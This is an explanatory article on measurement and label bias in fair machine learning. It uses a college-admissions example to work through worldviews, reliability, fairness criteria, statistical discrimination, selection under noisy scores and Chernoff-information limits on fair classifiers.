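# Measurement and Label Bias in Fair Machine Learning: When Data Describe One Group Less Accurately

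## Constructs, observed data and how measurement can differ by group

Machine-learning models now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or release on bail. Fair machine learning is the field that studies whether such models treat groups of people differently, such as by sex or race, and how to correct the ones that do. Most of its methods compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so they depend on how accurate those records are. Measurement bias means that the recorded data are less accurate for one group than for another. Label bias is measurement bias in the recorded outcomes from which the model learns. If those outcomes are inaccurate, a model can appear fair when compared with them and still be unfair to the people they describe.

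A college that admits students by an entrance exam wants people with the ability to do the work, but it can't observe ability directly, so it uses the exam score. Ability is the *construct*, the quality on which the decision should depend. The score is a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. If the college uses a model to make the decision, the score becomes a *feature*, one of the model's inputs. The model learns from past students, and the outcome on file for each of them is the *label*. A typical label is "graduated within six years". It is also a proxy, and a student who works nights and graduates in the seventh year gets the same label as one who dropped out in the first month.

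If some applicants are still learning English, a wordy mathematics question tests their reading as well as their mathematics. In *Language, Dialect, and Register*, Solano-Flores (2006) treats all three as sources of measurement error in testing English learners, and reports that a test's dialect affects the dependability of scores as much as its language does. The exam could be a worse measure for English learners in two different ways. They might consistently score lower than equally able native speakers, or their scores might vary widely with the choice of questions, too high on one form of the exam and too low on the next.

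### Three spaces and two assumptions

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gave the field terms for the gap between people and their data. It describes the same people in three spaces. True qualities determine a person's position in *construct space*, while recorded data determine their position in *observed space*. *Decision space* contains the outcomes, such as admit and reject. Each space has a distance between any two points. In construct space, that distance is correct by definition because it is defined as how alike two people really are for the task.

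Two mappings connect the spaces. The first is an observation process that turns a person into a row of data, and it may add noise, combine several qualities into one number or lose some of them altogether. The second is the model, which maps the row to a decision. The college would like to map ability directly to admission, but it can only build the second mapping.

*Distortion* measures how far a mapping changes the distances between people. Write d for the distance before the mapping f and d′ for the distance after it. The distortion is the smallest number ρ such that, for every pair of people p and q,

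|d(p, q) − d′(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ

Suppose two applicants have abilities of 0.70 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and exam scores of 0.72 and 0.55. The gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.17, a change of 0.15. Distortion is the largest such change for any pair, so here it is at least 0.15. This makes it a strict measure, but it does not capture errors that affect everyone equally. An exam that takes 0.1 off every applicant's score leaves all the distances unchanged and has no distortion. If it takes 0.1 off only one group's scores, the distortion is 0.1, and only the distances between the groups change.

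Since nobody can see construct space, a designer has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues state two assumptions, which they also call worldviews:

- **What you see is what you get.** There is a mapping from construct space to observed space with distortion at most ε, where ε is some small number such as 0.01. For the college, this means that some combination of scores and grades compares applicants almost exactly as their true abilities would.
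- **We're all equal.** For any two groups, the Wasserstein distance between them in construct space is below a small ε. The Wasserstein distance treats each group's distribution as a heap of sand and counts the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other. Individuals may still differ as much as they like.

The assumptions "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal" can both hold, although the literature often presents them as opposites. The first is that the measurement is accurate, and the second is that the groups are equal in the trait being measured. Both hold when two equally able groups take an accurate exam. They conflict when the recorded data show a gap between groups, because either the gap is real or the measurement produced it.

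Friedler and colleagues call it *structural bias* when an observation process shifts groups relative to each other more than it distorts the distances within them. Their example is research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, the American admissions test, worked differently for African-American test-takers. They regard noise that affects everyone equally as a lesser problem, which ordinary noise-tolerant learning can handle under the "what you see is what you get" axiom. This fits a little awkwardly with the axiom as written, since one badly measured pair is enough to violate it. Noise can also be heavier in one group, in which case two groups with the same spread of ability end up with different spreads of scores.

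Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people who are close in construct space receive close decisions. If measurement is accurate, a designer can guarantee this by treating people with similar data similarly. A plain yes-or-no rule still fails, because two almost identical applicants near the cut-off can receive opposite decisions. Under structural bias, no procedure can guarantee this kind of fairness. Friedler and colleagues' group-level goal, *non-discrimination*, is that groups should not move apart, relative to each other, between construct space and decision space. Equalising decisions achieves this if the groups are equal in construct space, but otherwise it discriminates against the group with more of the relevant ability.

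"We're all equal" can also mean that two groups are born with the same potential, even if their abilities later differ. If one group goes to worse schools, its members may reach eighteen knowing less algebra, and an exam that measures algebra correctly will show a gap. Friedler and colleagues let the axiom cover this case too because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this hides where the gap arises. They add a *potential space* before construct space and separate "life's bias", which acts between potential and realised ability, from measurement bias, which acts between realised ability and the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same distinction. It matters in practice because a better exam can correct only measurement bias. Hertweck and colleagues also use two counterexamples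 to argue that tracing a gap to injustice or faulty measurement does not by itself settle whether decision rates ought to be equal.

### Random error, systematic error and the wrong quantity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply measurement methods from the social sciences to these questions, starting with the example of height. A measured height is the true height plus an error, ĥ = h + ε. With a decent ruler, the errors scatter around zero, so the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove that error, and a comparison of the sexes would exaggerate the difference in their average heights.

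Errors like the ruler's are *random*, and errors like those on the dating sites are *systematic*. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) connects random error with reliability and systematic error with validity. Reliability can be calculated as the share of a measure's variance that comes from the construct and not from error. Suppose ability has a variance of 100 in both groups. If the exam's error variance is 25 in group A, reliability there is 100/125, or 0.8. If it is 100 in group B, reliability is 100/200, or 0.5. The errors average zero in both groups, so each group's mean score is right, and checking only the means would not reveal the problem. But the college learns much less from a single score about a member of group B.

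Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking *test–retest reliability*, meaning whether repeated measurements agree when the construct has not changed. In one of their examples, a model used pupils' test results to rate a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. In another, the British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month window, so two monthly pay cheques could fall inside one window and count as a single month's income. If the developers had moved the window by a few days and compared the results, they might have caught the error.

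A third fault is that the proxy may measure the wrong thing. Income is a common stand-in for socioeconomic status, but even an exact income figure can misplace an artist with a large inheritance and tiny earnings. The best-known cases in fair machine learning are the use of health costs in place of health needs and arrests in place of offences. Measuring the proxy repeatedly or with a better instrument does not correct this fault.

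*Construct validity* is the broad question of whether measurements are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and split it into seven aspects. For the entrance exam they would run roughly as follows:

| Aspect | What to ask of the exam |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Do the questions cover all of the relevant ability, and nothing else? |
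| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other measures of ability that have already passed such checks? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores follow something they should not, such as reading speed in a mathematics paper? |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related things outside the exam, such as first-year grades? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out what researchers already know about ability? |
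| Consequential validity | What happens to applicants and schools once colleges use the scores? |

Discriminant and predictive validity are probably the most useful for detecting differences between groups, provided evaluators check each group separately. If applicants with equal scores later perform differently depending on their group, the score does not mean the same thing in both groups. Convergent validity is easier to misuse. Two risk scores that both rely on arrests will agree, but their agreement is not evidence that either one measures offending.

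The effect of a measurement error also depends on whether it is in a feature or the label. An error in a feature leaves the model with less information about a person. If the labels are good, an analyst can see the result, because the model makes more mistakes in the badly measured group. An error in the label changes what the model learns to predict. Analysts also evaluate the model against that label, so a model that reproduces the error scores well.

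Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias as a difference between groups in the probability that the observed label Ỹ equals the true label Y*. They describe three ways it can arise. The label may record a different quantity from the one of interest, which they call a *construct gap*. The measuring instrument may be less accurate for one group, as with pulse oximeters, which miss low blood oxygen more often in Black patients. Or the people who assign the labels may be biased. Labels can also favour one group without meeting this definition. If one in ten members of group A wrongly gets a good label, and one in ten members of group B wrongly gets a bad one, the labels are right 90% of the time in both groups, although every error favours A.

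### The best possible classifier and four criteria of fairness

A classifier turns features into a yes-or-no prediction. The *Bayes-optimal classifier* has the lowest error possible with those features, assuming full knowledge of how features and labels are related. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that it predicts "yes" whenever the probability of a positive label, given the features, is above one half. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the threshold changes. Suppose 55% of applicants with a score of 60 go on to graduate. The rule predicts success for all of them and is wrong for 45% of them, and nobody who knows only the score can do better. The lowest possible overall error depends on class separability, which is how well the features distinguish graduates from non-graduates and can be measured with Chernoff information. The Bayes-optimal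 classifier is optimal for predicting the label in the data, even if that label is biased.

To compare fairness criteria, imagine that the college tries out its model on 200 former students whose outcomes it knows, 100 from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated, model would admit | 40 | 16 |
| Graduated, model would reject | 10 | 4 |
| Did not graduate, model would admit | 10 | 16 |
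| Did not graduate, model would reject | 40 | 64 |

*Demographic parity* requires the same share of each group to receive positive decisions. The model would admit 50 of 100 in group A and 32 of 100 in group B, so it fails.

*Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, meaning that graduates in both groups have the same chance of admission. The rates are 40/50 and 16/20, both 80%, so the model satisfies the criterion.

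*Equalized odds* also requires the false positive rate, the share of non-graduates whom the model would admit, to be equal across groups. The rates are 10/50 and 16/80, both 20%, so the model meets this criterion too.

*Sufficiency* requires that people given the same score or decision have the same actual chance of the outcome, whichever group they are in. The model does not meet this requirement, because 40 of the 50 people it would admit from group A graduated (80%), compared with 16 of the 32 from group B (50%).

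When the groups graduate at different rates, a model that makes mistakes cannot satisfy both equalized odds and sufficiency. This conflict was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach regard the dispute as a disagreement about values expressed in statistical terms.

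Of the four criteria, only demographic parity does not need the outcome column. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025) classes equalized odds as a "bias-preserving" measure because the errors it balances between groups are counted against the labels as recorded.

### Matching criteria to assumptions

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, worked out which criterion suits which assumption. They test for *disparity amplification*, which occurs when the gap between groups in a model's decisions is larger than the gap between them in the construct. For yes-or-no outcomes, the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates. In the table, the model's gap is 50% minus 32%, or 18 points, while the gap in recorded graduation is 50% minus 20%, or 30 points. The model therefore doesn't amplify the disparity if the record is accurate, but it does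 if the groups are really equal, because the true gap is then zero.

On their account, an assumption supports a criterion if every model that meets the criterion is free of amplification and a model that predicted the construct perfectly would also meet it. "We're all equal" supports demographic parity because equal decision rates leave no gap to amplify, and a perfect model would select equal groups at equal rates. "What you see is what you get" supports equalized odds, as the table shows. Graduates have an 80% chance of admission and non-graduates 20%, whichever group they belong to, so the admission rates can differ only because the groups contain different shares of graduates. The 30-point gap in those shares is multiplied by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives the 18-point gap in admission rates.

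Yeom and Tschantz prove that if the record is accurate and the college imposes demographic parity anyway, accuracy averaged over the two groups cannot exceed one minus half the true gap, or 85% here. The college could reach 85% by admitting only the 50 people from group A who would graduate, and from group B the 20 who would graduate and 30 who would not. In the opposite mismatch, where the groups are equal but the record is biased, equalized odds permits amplification.

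Sufficiency, which they study as predictive parity, does badly on this test whatever one assumes. Suppose a model admits 99% of group A and 1% of group B, almost regardless of merit. The individuals can be chosen so that, in both groups, about 50% of those admitted and 20% of those rejected graduate. Sufficiency then holds even though the groups' admission rates differ by 98 percentage points.

Most real cases presumably lie between the two worldviews, and Yeom and Tschantz represent this with a number α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. "We're all equal" corresponds to α = 0. "What you see is what you get" implies α = 1, but α = 1 does not imply "what you see is what you get", because the recorded gap can match the true gap while the record is wrong about many individuals. This means α does not measure noise that leaves the group rates unchanged. The college's model amplifies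 nothing as long as α is at least 0.6, but the absence of amplification does not show that a model is fair. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of a model that is always right about one group and always wrong about the other, yet selects half of each.

The table does not determine α for this college. Perhaps only 20 members of group B were capable of succeeding. Or perhaps 50 were, as in group A, but 30 of them needed more than six years to graduate because they had jobs, so the file lists them as failures. If the model treats those 30 like everyone else with that label, it would admit six of them. Its true positive rate in group B would then be 22 out of 50, or 44%, against 80% in group A, and the equalized odds in the table would hold only for the recorded labels. Both explanations produce the same 200 rows, and even two million rows would not distinguish them. Li and colleagues make the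 general point that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because the term refers to a construct that the data do not contain.

People therefore argue for a worldview on other grounds, and much depends on what they name as the construct. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) consider models that flag students who need help. They accept that grading is biased but choose "what you see is what you get" because a student's final average follows from the grades already on file, and so they recommend equalized odds. This reasoning works if the university wants to predict the final average itself, but if the average stands for what students have understood, the label contains the grading bias. Measuring that bias would require a second measurement that does not share it, such as blind re-marking or, for the college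 with the six-year rule, a letter to its former students ten years on.

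## How noisier features distort scores and selection

A college with perfect labels can still misjudge applicants if its exam is less reliable for one group than for another. Economists worked out the consequences for hiring in the 1970s. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, imagined an employer who dislikes no group and wants productive workers, but knows only each applicant's test score and race or sex. This employer will treat applicants with equal scores differently if their groups differ in average ability, spread of ability or test reliability. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, which Phelps called "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". He discussed differences in test reliability only in a short paragraph near the end, but Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, examined them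 at length because they thought this explanation fit the evidence better.

### The best estimate from a noisy score

Write q for a person's ability, u for the noise and y = q + u for the score. Ability and noise both follow normal distributions, and the noise averages zero and is unrelated to ability. The best estimate of q from y then lies on a straight line, the regression of ability on score. Its slope is the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of the score. Since the noise is unrelated to ability, that covariance is just the variance of ability, and the slope is

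γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

This is the reliability of the test. The line passes through the group mean a, which is the same for scores as for ability, so the estimate is

q̂ = a + γ(y − a)

The estimate is the group mean plus the reliability, γ, times the score's distance from that mean. If the test has no noise, γ is 1 and the estimate equals the score. If the test is all noise, γ is 0 and everyone in the group has the group mean as their estimate.

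The exam in the previous section had a reliability of 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. If ability has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, the noise variances are 0.25 and 1. An applicant with a score of 2 then has an estimated ability of 1.6 in group A and 1.0 in group B. The estimate is lower in group B because half of the variance in its scores is noise, so noise accounts, on average, for half of a score of 2.

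The correction raises scores below the mean, so a score of −2 becomes an estimate of −1.6 in group A and −1.0 in group B. The estimates average zero in both groups, so an employer who pays people their estimated ability pays both groups the same on average. Aigner and Cain therefore decline to call this economic discrimination against a group, although able workers in group B earn less than equally able workers in group A. They also note that a constant error does no harm, because an employer who knows that one group's scores are 0.1 too low can add 0.1 back.

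Aigner and Cain then looked for ways in which an unreliable test could lower a group's average pay. One possibility is that employers dislike risk. After the employer has seen the score, the remaining variance of ability is Var(q)(1 − γ), which is 0.2 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so an employer who dislikes uncertainty will pay group B less. Aigner and Cain doubted that this explains much. Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30% less than white workers with the same schooling, which seemed too large a discount for risk. Also, big firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, the least cautious employers would bid up the wages of underpaid workers, and a large discount would make it profitable to develop a better test.

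*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys later versions of the model. In one, by Lundberg and Startz, workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they apply for jobs. The investment pays more when the test reflects skill more accurately, and the optimal investment is proportional to the test's reliability. With the reliabilities above, group B would invest five-eighths as much as group A. The difference in measurement alone would then produce a real difference in skill, which a perfect exam introduced later would correctly record.

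### What happens at a cut-off

Aigner and Cain found a second way an unreliable test can hurt a group, which they thought was more relevant to college admissions than to wages. The correction raises the estimates of low scorers in group B, but they gain nothing from this if everyone below a cut-off gets nothing. High scorers in the group still lose because the correction lowers their estimates. In Aigner and Cain's extreme example, the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, and employers hire only people whose estimated ability is above the common average. Half of the first group is then hired, and none of the second.

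Suppose the college admits everyone above 1 on the scale used here. The share of each group that gets in depends on what the college compares with the cut-off:

| What must exceed 1 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True ability | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Raw score | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| Corrected estimate | 13.2% | 7.9% |

Noise spreads out the raw scores, especially in group B, the noisier group, where the standard deviation is 1.41 against 1.12 in group A. A high cut-off on raw scores therefore over-selects people from group B. The correction pulls the estimates towards the mean and leaves standard deviations of 0.71 in group B and 0.89 in group A. Both are below the true value of 1, but group B's estimates are bunched more tightly, so a high cut-off on the corrected estimates under-selects people from that group.

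A higher cut-off makes the second effect stronger. At a cut-off of 2, corrected estimates admit about 1.3% of group A and 0.2% of group B. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which employers have more signals about one group. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that members of this group fill every job approaches one.

Admission rates hide a good deal of what happens to individuals. The following table gives the chance of admission for people of a given true ability, again with a cut-off of 1:

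| True ability | Raw score, A | Raw score, B | Corrected, A | Corrected, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 93% | 50% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 98% | almost 100% | 84% |

Under raw scores, group B gets more places overall, but its members with an ability above 1 are less likely to be selected than equally able members of group A. The extra places all go to people whose noisy scores put them above the cut-off although their ability is below it. The true positive rate is lower in group B under both rules, so neither satisfies equal opportunity.

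Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, prove a general version of the result for corrected estimates. Their college has several features for each applicant, such as grades, letters and a test, and knows how biased and how noisy each one is for each group. It weights each feature by its *precision*, which is one divided by the noise variance. This cancels the bias completely but not the effect of the difference in noise. If the college admits fewer than half of its applicants, the group with the lower total precision gets less than its share of places, and its highly able members are less likely to get in than equally able members of the other group. The gap closes only for applicants so able that they are admitted even when their features understate their ability. In this model the precisions of independent features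 add up, so group B would need four exams like its present one to match the single exam in group A.

Constant bias and extra noise can also offset each other in a group's admission rate. If the exam took about 0.26 off every score in group B, raw scores would admit 18.6% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But an applicant with an ability of 2 would have a 77% chance of admission in group B and a 98% chance in group A.

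### Filling a fixed number of places

Most colleges have a set number of places and move the cut-off until the places are filled. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. In its model, the evaluator's estimates are right on average for both groups but noisier for one. The paper calls this difference *implicit variance* because the evaluator does not know about it. It suggests that inexperience can be a cause. For example, only one woman headed a top-40 French company between 2016 and 2020, so evaluators had little practice in judging women for such posts. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) models a related cause. If an employer gives weight E to a subjective impression that is noisier for minority applicants, and the rest to an objective signal that is equally noisy for everyone, the extra variance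 for minority applicants is proportional to E², so raising E from 0.2 to 0.8 would multiply it by 16, other things equal.

Emelianov and colleagues prove that ranking by raw estimates takes a larger share of the noisier group when fewer than half of the candidates get places, and a smaller share when more than half do. Ranking by corrected estimates does the reverse. To see the sizes involved, take 1,000 applicants from each group, the same exam as before and 200 places:

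| Rule | From A | From B | Average true ability of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 74 | 126 | 1.36 |
| Equal shares of each group | 100 | 100 | 1.41 |
| Highest corrected estimates | 126 | 74 | 1.42 |

Equal shares (demographic parity) gives the college better students than raw ranking does. Emelianov and colleagues prove that this always holds in their model unless exactly half of the candidates get places, when the two rules agree. As the number admitted from group B increases, the average ability of admitted students rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak is at 74 and raw ranking admits 126, so admitting 100 under equal shares must give a higher average than raw ranking. The four-fifths rule, an American guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's, never does worse than raw ranking in this model.

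Papers in this field usually present fairness rules as reducing accuracy, so the theorem is striking, but it assumes that the groups have the same distribution of ability, a strong form of "we're all equal", and that the evaluator does not correct for the noise. A later version of the work, *On fair selection in the presence of implicit and differential variance* (2022), finds that if the evaluator knows and uses the noise variances, the same rules lower the quality of the selection by a limited amount. In the table, the quality falls from 1.42 to 1.41. Demographic parity also does not make group B's exam more accurate, so the college still passes over many of that group's best applicants.

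Emelianov and colleagues tested demographic parity on the marks of 384,977 candidates in India's 2009 joint entrance exam. They treated the marks as true ability and added noise with a standard deviation of 10 for men and between 10 and 100 for women. When the noise for women was large and places were few, demographic parity raised the average true mark of the selected students by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar for both sexes, it lowered the average by about 2%, because more men than women had very high true marks. The theorem therefore holds fairly well when marks are not normally distributed and the groups differ somewhat. Because the noise was simulated, these results don't measure how noisy real admissions are.

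They also looked at shortlists, where the evaluator picks some candidates using noisy estimates, learns their true quality, and then makes the final selection. When 10% of candidates were finally selected, equal shares on the shortlist raised the quality of the selection by up to 40% if the shortlist was short, but lowered it by at most 2% at some intermediate lengths. With a longer shortlist, equal shares could leave the final selection more unequal than raw ranking would.

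### Equal noise, unequal errors

So far the noise has differed between groups, but errors can also differ when everyone's features have the same amount of noise. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear regression with correct labels, unlimited data and one true relationship that holds for everyone. The regression's errors still differ between groups if the groups differ in mean or variance.

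The cause is *attenuation*. Noise in a feature flattens the fitted line because part of the feature's variation has nothing to do with the outcome. If the outcome truly rises by β for each unit of ability, the fitted slope is γβ, where γ is now the reliability in the whole population. The flattened line still passes through the overall mean, so its predictions are too low, on average, for a group above that mean and too high for a group below it. Overestimating future grades helps a college applicant, but overestimating the risk of reoffending harms a defendant.

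In Khani and Liang's example, the outcome equals ability. One group has mean 1 and variance 0.5, the other has mean 4 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1 for everybody. The lower-scoring group is twice as large as the other. (One sentence of the paper gives the sizes the other way round, but its figures require this order.) The overall mean is then 2. The overall variance is 8/3, made up of 2/3 within the groups and 2 between them. This gives

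slope = (8/3) / (8/3 + 1) = 8/11

intercept = (1 − 8/11) × 2 = 6/11

The average prediction for the lower-scoring group is 14/11, which is 3/11 too high. For the higher-scoring group it is 38/11, which is 6/11 too low. The average errors differ by 9/11, or about 0.82, while the groups' true averages are 3 apart.

Their Proposition 1 gives the general rule. Let Δμ and ΔV be the differences between the groups' means and variances of ability, group 1 minus group 0, and let p₁ and p₀ be the groups' shares of the population. For a single feature,

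gap in average error = |(1 − γ)β Δμ|

gap in squared error = |(1 − γ)²β² ΔV − (p₁ − p₀)((1 − γ)β Δμ)²|

More noise lowers γ and widens the first gap. The second gap depends on which group is more spread out and on group size, because the overall mean lies closer to the larger group. In the example, the average squared error is 0.64 for the larger group and 0.90 for the smaller one. More data would not help, because the learner is already assumed to have unlimited data. The proposition applies to predicting a number with a straight line. Yes-or-no classifiers face a separate limit that depends on how separable the classes are.

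### Telling the model who belongs to which group

An obvious remedy is to give the regression group membership as an extra feature. It can then fit two parallel lines, one through each group's mean. This brings back the formula for Phelps's employer, with the same reliability for both groups. In the example the slope falls to 0.4, because only the variation within groups now counts as signal, and the lines are 1.8 apart. The results change as follows:

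| | Without group membership | With group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, lower-scoring group | 0.27 too high | 0 |
| Average error, higher-scoring group | 0.55 too low | 0 |
| Squared error, lower-scoring group | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Squared error, higher-scoring group | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Average difference in prediction between equally able people from different groups | 0 | 1.8 |

When the regression includes group membership, predictions improve for both groups and the gaps between them shrink. But two people with a true ability of 2.5 now get average predictions of 1.6 and 3.4, depending on their group. Khani and Liang prove that this trade-off holds generally in their model, and the noisier the features, the more weight the regression puts on group membership. Able members of a low-scoring group benefit when one regression line is used for everyone, but once membership is included,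 their group's average lowers their predictions, as it would with Phelps's employer. Phelps mentions one way to prevent this, the Boston Symphony Orchestra's practice of holding auditions behind a screen.

The two models also respond differently if the group means become equal. The gap in average error disappears at once for the model without group membership. The model with group membership still uses the old difference between the groups, which fades only as new data dilute the old. After nine new batches the size of the original one, roughly a tenth of the gap remains.

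Khani and Liang checked these predictions on three real datasets: crime rates in 1,994 American communities, final grades for 20,798 law students, and final grades for 649 secondary-school students. They added equal noise to every feature except group membership, or removed features one at a time, which is like adding enormous noise to them. The law-school data allow the clearest comparison because the same records can be split by race or by sex. Average grades differ by 0.87 standard deviations between white and non-white students, but by only 0.005 between men and women. In the model without group membership, noise widened the gaps in average error and squared error between white and non-white students, but not between men and women.

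The other two datasets mostly fit the theory as well. In the crime data, where communities grouped by race differ in both mean and variance, added noise widened the gap in squared error. In the data on secondary-school students, grouped by sex, added noise widened the gap in average error but not in squared error. The weight on group membership grew with the noise wherever the group means differed.

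These features already contained errors before Khani and Liang added more, and the true relationships were not linear. The experiments therefore support the mechanism even when the proofs' assumptions don't hold, but they don't show how much of the original gap in each dataset came from noise. Khani and Liang also couldn't directly measure how differently the models treat equally able people, because no dataset records true ability. They used the weight on group membership as a substitute, which is exact only if the features measure the same thing in both groups.

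## Class separability and the limit it sets on fair classifiers

When a college predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an applicant will graduate, its mistakes depend on how much the scores of future graduates and non-graduates overlap. If noise increases the overlap in one group, the college will make more mistakes about that group even with the best possible algorithm. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, used this to explain why a classifier usually becomes less accurate when its designers force it to be fair.

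### Two groups and four distributions

In their model, each person has a true feature X_a in construct space, such as ability, and a label Y, such as whether the person would graduate. The college sees only a score

X = f_{Y,Z}(X_a)

where Z is the person's group. The subscripts allow the observation process f to differ between groups, and also between graduates and non-graduates of the same group. It may add noise as well. The label passes through unchanged, so the model has no label bias.

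This produces four score distributions. P₀ and P₁ are the distributions for the non-graduates and graduates of group B, the worse-measured group, and Q₀ and Q₁ are those for group A. Dutta and colleagues assume that the college knows all four exactly, as if it had unlimited data, and that it may use a different rule for each group. They also assume at first that half of each group would graduate.

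A score favours admission if it is more common among graduates than among non-graduates. For group B, the *log-likelihood ratio* measures this:

T(x) = log [P₁(x) / P₀(x)]

The college admits applicants whose T(x) is at least some threshold τ. With equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates, τ = 0 gives the Bayes-optimal classifier. A higher τ rejects more non-graduates but also more graduates. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood-ratio rule like this one has the lowest possible false negative rate for any given false positive rate, so studying these rules is enough to find the limit for all classifiers.

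### Chernoff information

Exact error rates are often hard to calculate, so Dutta and colleagues work with a bound on them. For any positive u, T is at least τ exactly when e^{uT} is at least e^{uτ}. Markov's inequality then gives

false positive rate ≤ E[e^{uT} | Y = 0] / e^{uτ}

The best choice of u makes the right-hand side as small as possible. This turns the bound into e^{−E_FP(τ)}, where

E_FP(τ) = max over u > 0 of { uτ − log E[e^{uT} | Y = 0] }

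E_FP is the *error exponent* of the false positive rate. A larger exponent means a lower cap on that rate. The false negative rate has a similar exponent, E_FN, which uses negative values of u and the scores of graduates. For the overall error, Dutta and colleagues take the smaller of the two exponents, because the more frequent kind of mistake accounts for most of the total.

At τ = 0 the two exponents are equal. Their common value is the Chernoff information:

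C(P₀, P₁) = −min over 0 < u < 1 of log Σₓ P₀(x)^{1−u} P₁(x)^u

For continuous scores, an integral replaces the sum. If graduates and non-graduates have the same score distribution, the sum is 1 for every u and C is 0. The less the two distributions overlap, the smaller the sum and the larger C. Any other threshold raises one exponent above C and lowers the other below it, so the overall exponent can't exceed C.

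For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², the best u is one half, and the formula reduces to

C = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / 8σ²

The bound is loose for a single score. If C is 2, each error rate is at most e^{−2}, or 13.5%, but for normal distributions the actual rate is 2.3%. Chernoff information describes the error more closely when each person is observed many times. With n independent observations, the best achievable error shrinks roughly in proportion to e^{−nC}.

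### Noise in one group's scores

Suppose scores in group A are normal with mean 0 for non-graduates and mean 4 for graduates, both with variance 1. Group B has the same abilities, but its exam adds noise with a variance of 1, so its scores have the same means and a variance of 2. Chernoff information is 16/8 = 2 in group A and 16/16 = 1 in group B.

The best cut-off is 2 in both groups, halfway between the means. It misclassifies 2.3% of group A and 7.9% of group B. The two kinds of mistake are equally common within each group, so the college rejects 2.3% of group A's graduates and 7.9% of group B's. This violates equal opportunity, even though the college applies the same cut-off to everyone and uses the most accurate rule available for each group.

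Dutta and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 1. If C(P₀, P₁) equals C(Q₀, Q₁), the best classifiers for the two groups have equal false negative exponents. If C(P₀, P₁) is smaller, the exponents differ, and no classifier for group B can have an overall exponent above C(P₀, P₁). This limit holds for a given set of features. They also prove that adding a feature raises the limit whenever that feature carries information about the label that the others lack.

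The college can still equalize the false negative rates by moving the cut-offs, but by Lemma 3, at least one group's classifier is then worse than the best one for that group. Because the groups have different values of C, two equal exponents cannot both match them. At least one group must therefore have a threshold other than 0, which lowers that group's overall exponent. The table gives the results for the noisy exam, with group A's figure first in each cell.

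| | Cut-offs | False negatives | False positives | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 2 / 2 | 2.3% / 7.9% | 2.3% / 7.9% | 2.3% / 7.9% |
| Lower B's cut-off | 2 / 1.17 | 2.3% / 2.3% | 2.3% / 20.4% | 2.3% / 11.3% |
| Raise A's cut-off | 2.59 / 2 | 7.9% / 7.9% | 0.5% / 7.9% | 4.2% / 7.9% |
| Move both cut-offs | 2.38 / 1.71 | 5.3% / 5.3% | 0.9% / 11.3% | 3.1% / 8.3% |

Raising group A's cut-off is the solution in Lemma 4, where the college makes the smallest of the four exponents as large as possible while keeping the two groups' false negative exponents equal. Group B's best classifier limits how large that smallest exponent can be, and group A's false negative exponent has to come down to match. Dutta and colleagues note that people often regard this as actively harming the privileged group. In Lemma 5, the college therefore leaves group A's classifier unchanged and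 lowers group B's cut-off, which makes group B's classifier less accurate overall.

The last row, which is not in the paper, gives the fewest total mistakes if the groups are the same size, but both classifiers are somewhat worse than their best. Lemma 4 does not cover this compromise because it concerns only the worst exponent.

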